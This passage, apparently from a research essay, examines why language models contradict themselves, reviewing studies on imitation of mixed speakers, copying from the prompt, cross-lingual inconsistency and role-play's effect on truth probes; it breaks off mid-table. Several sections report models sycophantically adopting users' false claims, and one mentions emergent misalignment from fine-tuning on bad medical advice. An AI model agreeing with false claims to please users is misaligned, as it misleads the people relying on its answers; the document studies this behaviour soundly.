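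When the corpus has a single author, every contradiction is an error, so larger models should make fewer. When it has two, the explanations lead to different predictions about the disputed facts. As in the textbook and newsletter example, a small model that can't link the answers to the styles will contradict itself about half the time, whether or not the style changes. If better models are better imitators, the rate should rise towards 100% when the style changes and fall towards zero when it doesn't. On facts that both authors accept, it should fall towards zero in both cases. If contradictions instead fell with size even when the style changed, larger models would be resolving the disagreement rather than reproducing it. The shuffled corpus would show whether conflicting text is enough to cause contradictions without speakers to imitate.

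Nobody seems to have published the whole experiment, but several studies have done parts of it. Andreas used an encyclopedia with disagreeing authors, but only one network. Pham and colleagues trained pairs of models on biographies of the same invented people. For one model in each pair, the biographies gave conflicting accounts of where half the people had studied or worked, and for the other they gave only one version. In GPT-2 XL, both models' confidence in an answer rose from layer to layer until about the last eight layers, where it fell in the model trained on conflicting accounts. The other three model families showed the same pattern. None of the text identified its speakers, so the models had no cue for which version to give.

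*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of size. It trained models of 3.5 million to 3 billion parameters on maths problems that appeared equally often with right and wrong solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, models of 418 million parameters and up put 49–51% of their probability on the right solution. A model that samples from such a split will contradict itself about half the time, and a sevenfold increase in size made no difference. When the errors were random, the right solution did slightly better, at 54–57%. So, at these sizes, greater capability did little to remove a disagreement that was consistent in the training text. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where models favoured the right solution at every size tested.

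Training on many speakers can make a model more accurate than any one of them, depending on how its answers are chosen. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 on text by simulated experts who each had their own false beliefs about one set of invented facts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when the program always picked the most probable answer. The experts' errors were independent, so few experts shared any one wrong answer, and the right answer was usually the most common. *Transcendence* (2024) had earlier shown something similar in chess, where models outplayed the people they learned from. But when the program in the GPT-2 experiment sampled at random, accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20%. With accuracy that low and errors scattered, two runs would rarely agree.

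More speakers can therefore mean more contradictions or fewer, depending on whether the speakers make the same mistakes and how the model chooses its answer. A full experiment would have to vary both. Abreu and colleagues measured accuracy, not contradictions, and their experts had no distinguishing style. Joshi and colleagues named their speakers but didn't compare models of different sizes.

Researchers could run the experiment on more realistic text by labeling each training document with its source, such as its web domain. *The SMeL Test* suggests such labels as a way to teach models to judge sources. The result would still only show what imitation looks like in a model that has learned it, and how that changes with the model's size. To find out how many of a commercial chatbot's contradictions come from imitation, researchers would have to look for the same pattern in the chatbot's own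 answers.

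## Whether answers follow cues about the writer or the user

Changing a cue in the prompt often changes a model's answer, for several possible reasons. Suppose a user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney", then asks what the capital is, and the model answers "Sydney". The model may have inferred that the text comes from someone who believes this, and continued it as that person would. It may have replied as an Assistant who could have said "Canberra" but tends to agree with users. Or it may have repeated "Sydney" because the word was already in the prompt.

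The mixture-of-speakers account directly predicts only that a model will continue in the voice of the writer it infers. An Assistant that agrees with everyone is still a single speaker, like the dishonest car dealer, even though its answers contradict each other across conversations. A model can also copy a word from the prompt without imitating any speaker.

Chats complicate the prediction because the user and the Assistant are different writers, so a good imitator shouldn't automatically give the Assistant the user's beliefs. But the user's beliefs can still be evidence about who is replying, since people often write to others who share their outlook. For example, someone who believes in astrology might write to an astrologer for advice.

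### Telling the mechanisms apart

Researchers can separate these mechanisms by changing one feature of the prompt at a time:

| Change to the prompt | Continuing as the inferred writer | Adapting to the user | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user but state no answer | Answers may shift towards those common in the user's group | Answers shift towards those that might suit the user | No shift |
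| Attribute a false answer to a stranger instead of the user | Weaker effect | Weaker effect | Same effect |
| Tell the model that the user won't see the reply | Same effect | Weaker effect | Same effect |
| Describe the false answer without using its words | Same effect | Same effect | Little or no effect |
| Add a true sentence about something else | No loss of accuracy | No loss of accuracy | Errors that repeat the sentence's words |
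| Add false sentences about something else | More errors of many kinds | Little effect | Errors that repeat the sentences' words |

The unrelated conspiracy theories that made GPT-3 less truthful on TruthfulQA are an example of the last change, and copying can't easily explain their effect. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) reports a weaker result for GPT-4. After ten question-and-answer pairs with untruthful answers, GPT-4's truthfulness became much less consistent, but its average didn't change drastically. The other models in that experiment seemed stable.

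### Agreement with the user

Early research treated cue-following mainly as sycophancy, which means agreeing with users too readily, often at the expense of the truth. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) showed that models tend to repeat a user's political views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) studied how five chatbots agreed with users' mistaken claims and repeated their errors.

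Post-training could explain why chatbots agree with users, since developers often train them on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *When Truth Is Overridden* that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy across different kinds of training, and that it increased with model size.

Some evidence suggests that models adapt to the user they infer. According to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), earlier conversation increased models' mirroring of a user's political perspective only when the models could accurately infer it. Demographic details had no significant effect. A model that only copied the user's language wouldn't need to infer their politics accurately, but a conversation that reveals someone's politics probably also contains more political language to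 copy.

A cleaner test is to describe the user without mentioning any answer. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's chatbot Llama 3.3 70B a version of TruthfulQA with one correct and one plausible wrong answer to each question. In each run, the user claimed one of 18 identities, such as a high-school student, a Christian or a senior citizen. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities, or about 30 questions. The model may have changed its answer on more questions than this, because changes from wrong to right partly offset changes from right to wrong.

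Zhang and colleagues also trained truth probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Probes on the ten best heads distinguished true answers from false ones with 86–87% accuracy, whatever the user's identity. The information needed to answer therefore seems to have remained available when the user changed. But the stable average doesn't prove that it was available for every question, or that the model used it.

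The prompts contained no answer to copy, so this is better evidence that the model adapted to the user. But Zhang and colleagues measured only how often the model was right, so the result doesn't show that it answered as members of each group would.

Some of the variation may also come from adding a sentence to the prompt, whatever the sentence says. Stating a typical identity shifted accuracy by less than one percentage point from the average, while "I was born in 1985", a remark from a real conversation, changed it by about two points. An instruction not to use the user's identity almost eliminated the change from the 1985 remark but did not reduce the smaller effect of "I am interning at a company".

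### Whose claim the model follows

Models respond much more strongly when users state a belief. Wang and colleagues tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the user endorsed a wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Each model's rate differed by at most 4.4 points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

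The models agreed more often with first-person claims ("I believe") than with third-person ones ("they believe"), by an average of 13.6%. Copying the named option can't explain this difference, since both versions named the same one. But most of the agreement remained when someone else held the belief, so adapting to the user can't easily explain all the agreement.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 21 ways of presenting a claim on 14 models, using about 42,000 factual questions. The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy the most, by 29 percentage points to 28% when X was wrong. Attributing the claim to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues consider the "we" wording the strongest driver of sycophancy, but X is a reasonable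 reply to it, because the question asks what "we" think and the user has just said so.

Apparently credible sources also had more influence than users in an experiment on newer models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) took questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 answered correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer somewhat more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from the user's friend or another ordinary person. They adopted it far more often when it came from a source that seemed credible, such as a textbook or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user.

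Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both cases. To check that the models understood the difference, the researchers added a game in which one move earned points only if the user saw the reply.

They conclude that models treat claims in a prompt as evidence and give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims. This is a fourth mechanism, in addition to imitating the writer, pleasing the user and copying. It explains why the source of a claim matters and why hiding the reply from the user makes little difference. Training for approval may still be partly responsible, because a model that has learned to agree with users might keep doing so even when the user won't see the reply.

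### The attention heads that carry an opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked inside the network for the attention heads behind agreement. They selected science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly alone but got wrong when the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They then ran the prompt with the opinion again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the run without the opinion. The following score measures how far this restored the original answer:

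recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Δ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer. The three versions of Δ come from the run with the replaced output, the run with the opinion and the run without the opinion. A recovery of 0 means replacing the head's output had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

A few attention heads carried most of the opinion's influence. Replacing the outputs of four of them reduced agreement with the opinion on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. These heads act before the network has determined an answer, and the opinion then causes later heads to retrieve the wrong option.

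The early heads do more than copy words. When the user described the answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. None of the ten met the standard criteria for an induction head, a type of head that copies repeated text. They seem to carry a pointer that later heads use to find the user's preferred answer.

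Chen and colleagues found that when a user only asked "Are you sure?", the attention heads responsible for the model giving in were mostly different from those responsible when the user named an answer. Several of them seemed to suppress the original correct answer. The same model can therefore give in to users through different mechanisms, even when the behavior looks alike from outside.

To test whether post-training creates the early heads' role, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the user's opinion with the statement "The answer is (B)" for both the base and post-trained versions, because a base model may have no stable convention about who "I" and "you" are. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same in both versions.

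The ten early heads with the most influence in the post-trained model had an average recovery score of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. This comparison favours the post-trained model because the researchers chose the heads that were strongest in it. But early heads generally had larger effects after post-training, while the later heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed.

Since the base model's prompt contained no user, the mechanism probably didn't develop to please one. It may have developed to continue the text of a writer who had already given an answer, as the mixture account would suggest. Someone who has just written that the answer is B will nearly always write B again. But a network that used any answer in the prompt, whoever wrote it, would also write B.

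The stronger heads also don't prove that post-training made the model agree more often. The recovery score measures how much a head contributes to a change of answer on questions where the answer changes, not how often that happens.

Shapira and colleagues found further evidence that agreement with users depends on a more general mechanism. In two small chatbots, they set to zero 1,000 weights that supported this agreement. This also made the models respond less to claims from experts, textbooks and tools, even when those claims were correct. The models could still learn the meanings of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so the change hadn't damaged their use of context in general.

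### Copying without a speaker

Contextual entrainment is the tendency of a model to make words more probable just because they have appeared in the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested its effect on simple questions, such as which country Tokyo is in. They placed one of three texts before each question: a true sentence about something else ("Paris is part of France"), a false sentence about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"), or the model's own earlier answer to the question. The table gives the accuracy of the base and post-trained versions of three models:

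| Model | No added text | True sentence about something else | False sentence about the subject | Model's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, post-trained | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% | 69.0% |
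| Mistral-7B, post-trained | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% | 82.8% |

A false sentence in the prompt, such as one placing Tokyo in France, reduced the base Llama's accuracy from 79.4% to 22.4%. Either copying or imitation could explain this drop, since a writer who has just placed Tokyo in France can be expected to do so again. A true sentence, such as one placing Paris in France, reduced accuracy to 44.7%, which is better evidence of copying. A writer who knows where Paris is probably knows where Tokyo is too, so imitating that writer shouldn't lower accuracy. The model may sometimes have answered "France" because the word was in the prompt.

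Liu and Chu's probability measurements also support copying. Including a sentence in the prompt raised the average log-probability of its tokens by about 2.1 in both versions of Llama, which makes them roughly eight times as probable on average (e^2.1 ≈ 8), even though the sentence doesn't answer the question.

When Liu and Chu turned off the 2–4% of attention heads most consistently involved in this effect, it fell by nearly half on average across the six models. Accuracy after a true sentence improved in five of them, but only by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. The base Gemma still answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, so its low score probably has another cause. For instance, a base model given a statement and then a question may write more statements instead of answering.

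Accuracy also fell in two of the six models when the added text was the model's own earlier answer, by 4 points in the base Llama and 27.6 points in the post-trained Gemma. It rose slightly in the other four. This counts against explanations based on speakers or users, because the earlier answer introduces neither a new writer nor a user's opinion. A model that imitated the writer of that answer should repeat it.

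Copying can explain the drop if the model sometimes repeats the wrong part of its earlier answer, such as another country it mentioned. But copying the answer itself would leave accuracy unchanged, and we would expect a general tendency to copy to show up in more than two models. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for copying than the effect of the true sentence is.

Post-training reduced the harm from false sentences in all three models, and Llama's loss shrank from 57 points to about 24. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that post-training strengthened the heads that carry opinions, because those heads may matter more when Llama changes its answer, even if it does so less often.

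Another of Liu and Chu's experiments left more room for imitation. They presented an opinion on one subject, then asked a question on another from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. For example, they presented a statement from someone who wanted neighbours with the same language and customs, then asked about the importance of family. They classified each answer as closer to a supporting or an opposing statement.

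Answers that were supportive without any added text stayed supportive 82.1% of the time after a supporting opinion and 73.4% after an opposing one. Opposing answers stayed opposing 63.6% of the time after an opposing opinion and 54.9% after a supporting one. The opinion's direction changed both rates by about nine percentage points.

The model couldn't have copied its answer from an opinion on another subject, so it may have continued in the voice of someone with a particular outlook, or it may just have picked up a positive or negative tone. Many answers changed even when the opinion was on the same side, so imitation can explain only some of the instability.

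Copying also became weaker in larger models, except when the added sentence was a false statement about the subject of the question. In the Qwen3 family, the average increase in log-probability for a repeated opinion fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest. But an opinion in the prompt had a greater effect on the probability of other, related responses in larger models. Liu and Chu suggest that larger models are better at recognising topic and style, which would also make them better at inferring who is writing.

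### Cues in ordinary conversations

A model that goes along with claims in the prompt could often contradict itself in everyday use, even if it always imitates the same speaker. If one user in ten suggests the same wrong answer, and a chatbot accepts the suggestion half the time but otherwise answers correctly, the wrong answer will appear in 5% of conversations. Two conversations chosen at random will then contradict each other 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95).

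The experiments don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers added the false claims themselves. Chen and colleagues also found that only about a third of the questions Llama reliably answered correctly had any wrong option that the model would accept from a user. If two people ask the same neutral question in the same words and get different answers, neither a claim nor a description of the user can explain the difference.

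Changing an answer in response to the prompt can also be reasonable. If a chatbot corrects its answer after reading a good textbook, it contradicts what it says in conversations without the textbook, but we wouldn't want it to ignore the correction. Shapira and colleagues compared how readily models changed their answers when half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% of suggestions from users, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78%. But Opus 5 accepted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted 98%. A model can therefore seem more consistent partly because it learns less from what people tell it.

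A better test of imitation would use cues that suggest a group of writers but not an answer, such as the language of the question.

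## Why models answer differently in different languages

Someone who asks in Russian who invented the radio probably learned the history from Russian schoolbooks, so a model that imitates such people should be more likely to name Popov. But the language of a question can also affect what a model recalls. If it has read about a Korean actor only in Korean, it may fail to recall the facts when asked in Portuguese.

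Imitation and failed recall could both make a model contradict itself between languages. If imitation is the cause, the contradictions should mainly involve claims that nations dispute, and each answer should lean towards the side that people writing in that language usually take. Contradictions about undisputed facts, such as the capital of Canada, would suggest failed recall instead.

### How researchers measure agreement between languages

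An early measure of consistency between two languages divided the number of questions a model got right in both by the number it got right in at least one. This ignores questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced a score called RankC to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

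For each question, the model ranks the same list of N candidate answers in both languages, from most to least probable. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for the question is

Σⱼ wⱼ × P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N−j) / Σₖ e^(N−k)

Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so agreement at the top counts most. RankC is the average score over all the questions.

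In their worked example, a model has to name the original language of the film *The Godfather*, with three candidates:

| j | Top j when asked in English | Top j when asked in Spanish | P@j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Italian, English, Russian | Italian, Russian, English | 1 | 0.09 |

The score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88, which is high even though both first choices are wrong, since the film is in English. If the Spanish ranking had been English, Italian, Russian, the model would have been right in Spanish, but the score would have dropped to 0.33.

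We can infer little about a model's consistency from its accuracy unless the accuracy is nearly perfect. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in each of two languages. It could contradict itself on none of the questions if it gives the same wrong answers in both languages, or on as many as 40% if it gets different questions wrong in each.

Across 17 languages, Qi and colleagues found an average RankC of only 25% for BLOOM-3b, an open 3-billion-parameter model. RankC gives the first candidate at least 63% of the weight, so on average the model can have ranked the same answer first in two languages on at most 40% of questions. A BLOOM model about 13 times larger than the smallest one had an accuracy of 27.8%, up from 21.1%, but its RankC was only 26.3%, up from 23.1%. These models are old and weak, but researchers still use RankC, for instance in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual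 Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

The best predictor of consistency was how many word pieces two languages share. In a larger test on 53 languages, this measure had a correlation with RankC of 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for how closely the languages are related. Answers in Russian and Ukrainian usually agreed, but when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b answered "London" in Russian and "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two versions of this question shared few word pieces. The "Moscow" answer probably doesn't imitate any Ukrainian writer.

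### Facts recorded in only one language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses facts that a model would probably have learned in a single language. It draws 384 questions from articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia and translates each question into the other 11 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films (Tobias Meister).

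A model's transfer score is the share of questions it answers correctly in their original language that it also answers correctly in another language. GPT-4o scored 67% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65%, while four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 17% and 40%.

A stronger model can still have more mismatches between languages, because it gets more facts right in the original language that it can then get wrong in another. Gemini 2.0 Pro was right in both languages 41.6% of the time, so it must have been right about roughly 64% of the facts in the original language. It was therefore right in the original language but not the other in about 22% of cases. For Olmo 2 7B, the weakest of the open models, the same calculation gives about 8%. Some of these mismatches will be refusals or admissions of ignorance, which aren't contradictions.

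Increasing model size didn't solve the problem within the Qwen 2.5 family either. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about seven percentage points. The larger models learned more facts but carried over nearly the same share of them to other languages.

Few people who write in Portuguese know who dubs Brad Pitt in German, but those who don't know rarely write an answer, just as people who haven't seen a film rarely review it. Someone who does answer in Portuguese has probably looked it up. A model that imitated these writers would probably answer correctly, so it is hard to defend the mixture account by calling these failures good imitation.

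The pattern of failures also looks more like a problem of recall than of imitation. Gemini transferred facts much more easily between languages with the same script. In Japanese, it recalled 23.5% of the facts it knew in Portuguese, but in Indonesian it recalled 100% of the facts it knew in German. Indonesian is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet. Imitation doesn't easily explain this gap, because there is no obvious reason for Indonesians to know that much more about German television than Japanese people know about Brazil. The German figure is based on at most 16 questions, but the advantage of a shared script held across many pairs of languages.

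Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific help:

| Added to the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% |
| The name of the original language | 70.0% |
| The language and the article's title in that language | 75.8% |
| The article's text in the original language | 96.0% |

The last row rules out poor comprehension as the main cause, because the model could nearly always use a foreign-language fact when it was in its prompt. The rows above suggest that the model had stored some of the facts it failed to give, but needed a better cue to find them.

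*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin et al., 2026) found that newer models could supply this cue themselves. On the same questions, reasoning in the language of the question raised the share of correct transfers by 6 percentage points, reasoning in English raised it by 9, and reasoning in a language the model chose after considering where the fact came from raised it by 15.

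Switching to Japanese could also make the model imitate a Japanese writer. But Diskind and colleagues found similar gains (7, 12 and 16 points) on general facts that Wikipedia covers in every language they tested. Writers in those languages mostly agree on such facts, so a change of speaker shouldn't matter much. Consistency between languages also improved more than the gain in accuracy could explain.

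All the results on one-language facts assume that Wikipedia reflects what a model has read in each language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this assumption by controlling the training text. When the training data contained no Persian text about the relevant people and things, the transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9%.

### Where the network loses the answer

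Some of the inconsistency between languages seems to arise in the last few layers. According to *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), multilingual models process facts through most of their layers in a form that hardly depends on the prompt's language, and convert the result to the required language only near the end. In one case, a model asked a question in Chinese had "Ottawa" as its answer in the middle layers but produced the Chinese word for Toronto.

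This could still be imitation, if the network represents the truth and then writes what a mistaken person would say. We would then expect people writing in Chinese to confuse the two cities unusually often. In an example from *PolyFact* (2026), a model asked a question in Spanish ranked "London" highly in its later layers but ranked the Spanish form, "Londres", poorly. This is harder to explain as imitation, because speakers don't disagree about whether the two names refer to the same city. Training that rewarded consistent answers raised the Spanish form above the English one.

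Other failures begin earlier, when the network has to recognise what the question is about. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, added the subject's English name to prompts in other languages, and both accuracy and consistency improved substantially. The English name probably helps the network connect a foreign spelling to facts it has already stored, since it adds no information about who is writing.

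An experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that some languages share more of this storage than others. They edited BLOOM-3b's weights so that, in English, it favoured the false statement that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. Microsoft's share of the model's combined score for Apple and Microsoft then rose from 7% to 88% in Spanish, but only from 5% to 19% in Hungarian. The edit created a contradiction between English and Hungarian without changing anything about the speakers. They tried only six such edits, all of which followed this pattern.

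### Disputed borders and inventions

Territorial disputes provide the opposite kind of test, because people in different countries do give different answers. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, compiled BorderLines, a dataset covering 251 disputed territories and 49 languages. They asked models which country each territory belonged to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. The questions listed the claimants, so the models didn't have to recall their names.

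GPT-4 said in Russian that Crimea belonged to Russia, though it noted international recognition of Ukraine's claim. In Ukrainian, it said that Crimea belonged to Ukraine and that the annexation was illegal. But with the same plain prompt, its answers were consistent across languages in two other cases that Li and colleagues examined closely. It assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and Taiwan to the Republic of China in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

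For territories with a recognised controller, GPT-4 named that country 79.5% of the time in English, about 77% in that country's own language and 63.2% in the languages of rival claimants. Imitation would produce this drop in the rivals' languages, but poor recall could also cause some of it, because most disputes have only two claimants and a model that guesses wrongly will usually name the rival. GPT-4 probably performs best in English, so a better control would be a language it handles about as well as the rival's, but whose country has no stake in the dispute.

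Changing the speaker within the same language gives clearer evidence. The rate in the controller's language was 21.6% higher, in relative terms, than in the rivals' languages. This gap grew to 33.8% when GPT-4 had to begin its answer with "As a citizen of" the relevant country, and shrank to 10.2% when it had to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper". Poor recall in some languages can't easily explain these changes.

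The peacekeeper prompt made GPT-4's answers on Crimea consistent across languages, but made it assign the Golan Heights to Israel in Hebrew and to Syria in Arabic. Another prompt, which had the model consider each territory's language and religion, reversed the answers on Crimea, giving "Ukraine" in Russian and "Russia" in Ukrainian. Imitation of national opinion would be unlikely to produce this reversal.

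More recent models show a similar but milder pattern on disputed inventions. Guey and colleagues collected about 76,000 answers from 11 models in June 2026. The models named Popov in 85% of Russian answers and about 48% of answers in other languages. Asking in Chinese raised the rate for Bi Sheng, who developed movable type, by 19 percentage points, and asking in Portuguese raised the rate for the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont by 15. The models named Bell, Newton and the Wright brothers in nearly every answer to the relevant questions, whatever the language.

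Only 4.6% of the answers gave one inventor as settled fact and left out the rivals, so most of the differences were in emphasis, and few answers contradicted each other outright. The same models named Popov in about half their answers in other languages, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for his absence from the rest. They recalled him less reliably in those languages or gave him less prominence.

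### The same facts with and without a conflict

Undisputed facts and border disputes differ in more than whether sources disagree. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only whether the sources disagreed. They gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked about a fact from the non-English article. In one condition, the English article didn't mention the fact. In the other, a language model had inserted a conflicting version, such as a different date, into the English article. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned them in training.

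When the English article omitted the fact, the five large commercial models did about as well when asked in English as when asked in the other language. Three smaller open models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse in English. When the articles conflicted, every model favoured the article written in the language of the question. On average, the models gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in its own language than when asked in English.

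Swapping the articles' roles reversed the effect. When the English article contained the original fact, GPT-5.5 gave that fact 76.5% of the time in English and 20.4% in the other languages.

The mixture account fits this result better than the alternatives do. A person writing in Korean will usually rely on Korean sources, and a model that imitates such people will do so too. A failure to recall facts can't explain the result, because both articles were in the prompt. A failure to read the other language can't explain it either, at least in the large models, because they read that language well enough when there was no conflict.

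However, the conflicts were artificial. The inserted dates didn't come from any Korean or English tradition, so the models weren't reproducing a disagreement they had learned from people. They may just favor the document that matches the question's language. This preference could come from imitation, or from post-training that rewards answers suited to the user. It was easy to override in the smaller models. A small amount of further training reduced the gap in Llama 3.1 8B from 63 points to 1.5, although the training rewarded one of the two versions and didn't teach the model to report the conflict.

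### Do the answers match what people say in surveys?

If a model imitates the people who write in each language, its opinions should differ between languages as theirs do. The World Values Survey can help check this. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each country, and has over 50 translations, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers can therefore ask a model the same questions that respondents were asked, in the same words.

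A model has adapted to each language's speakers only if the differences between its answers in two languages match the differences between the two groups' answers. Suppose 80% of people who answer in one language agree with a statement, and 60% of those who answer in another. A model that agrees 70% of the time in both languages is within ten points of each group, but it hasn't adapted to either.

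So far, models' cultural leanings appear to match survey results poorly. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Arora and colleagues turned cultural survey questions into prompts and found only a weak correlation between the models' leanings and the survey results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation by Tao and colleagues of five GPT models, all of which gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Li and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that asking a model to answer as a member of a particular culture can reduce this bias somewhat.

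These results are evidence against the idea that a model can faithfully imitate a speaker of every language. They are weaker evidence against imitation in general, because a survey samples a country's population, while a model learns from whoever writes online. Several countries can also share a language, and where they disagree, no single answer in that language can match them all. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, compares models with Arabic-speaking respondents from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and with English-speaking respondents from Britain, Kenya and the United States.

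Researchers can also test whether a model has separate opinions in each language by changing its opinions in one of them, much as Qi and colleagues did with facts. According to *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), a model has one set of opinions if training that changes its political opinions in English also changes them in its other languages, and a separate set for each language if only the English ones change.

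The answers about disputed inventions match real communities most closely. Guey and colleagues counted the ways each inventor's country commemorates him, such as a banknote, a statue or a national holiday. Asking in the language associated with an inventor raised his chance of being mentioned, and the increase was larger for inventors commemorated in more ways. However, people in a country that puts an inventor on its banknotes presumably also write more about him, which would make him easier for a model to recall in their language.

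## Whether one stock of knowledge lies beneath the different voices

A model that plays Aristotle will output the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth. The network may still represent that claim as false, or playing the part may change what it represents as true. In the first case, every speaker would draw on the same stock of knowledge, and the contradictions would arise only when the model predicts what each speaker would say.

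This would explain how a model could have coherent knowledge and still say very inconsistent things. To imitate Aristotle well, a network needs information about what he believed, but it doesn't need a separate version of astronomy in which his beliefs are true. It could store each fact once, along with what various speakers think of it. We could then say, against Andreas, that the model as a whole has beliefs, because it would contain the same representation of a fact whichever speaker it was imitating.

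Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a preliminary example of a model speaking as someone who knows less than it does. Claude Haiku 3.5 normally simplifies the square root of 27 to 3√3. When the prompt tells it that it is a preschool student, it replies that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. Inside the network, representations of young children strengthen one for "I don't know". The knowledge must still be in the weights, since only the prompt changed. But the network may never have worked out 3√3 while answering as a child, so the example doesn't show that the right answer was active when the model said it didn't know.

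Networks can at least represent two points of view at once. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with short stories whose main character may be mistaken about something. Linear probes could accurately read from the network both what the character believed and what was true in the story.

### Historical characters with modern knowledge

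In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a historical character changes a model's representation of truth. The characters were ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, another model wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which the character would have accepted, and 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which the character would have rejected. One of Darwin's era-believed statements was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". All the statements are false, so a probe that detects only truth should score the two kinds alike.

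The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B into character in four ways. A system prompt described the person and the period. In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the person's name. Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 replies in the character's voice. Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this description, and then trained the model on descriptions of itself written in character. The model identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning, but only about half the time with 32 in-context examples.

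For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment. They then tested many kinds of false statements, including "historical evil" statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

They scaled the truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also tested the model's behaviour in two ways. In the first test, after the model made a false claim, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true.

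| Training | Rise in probe score for falsehoods | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's replies | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
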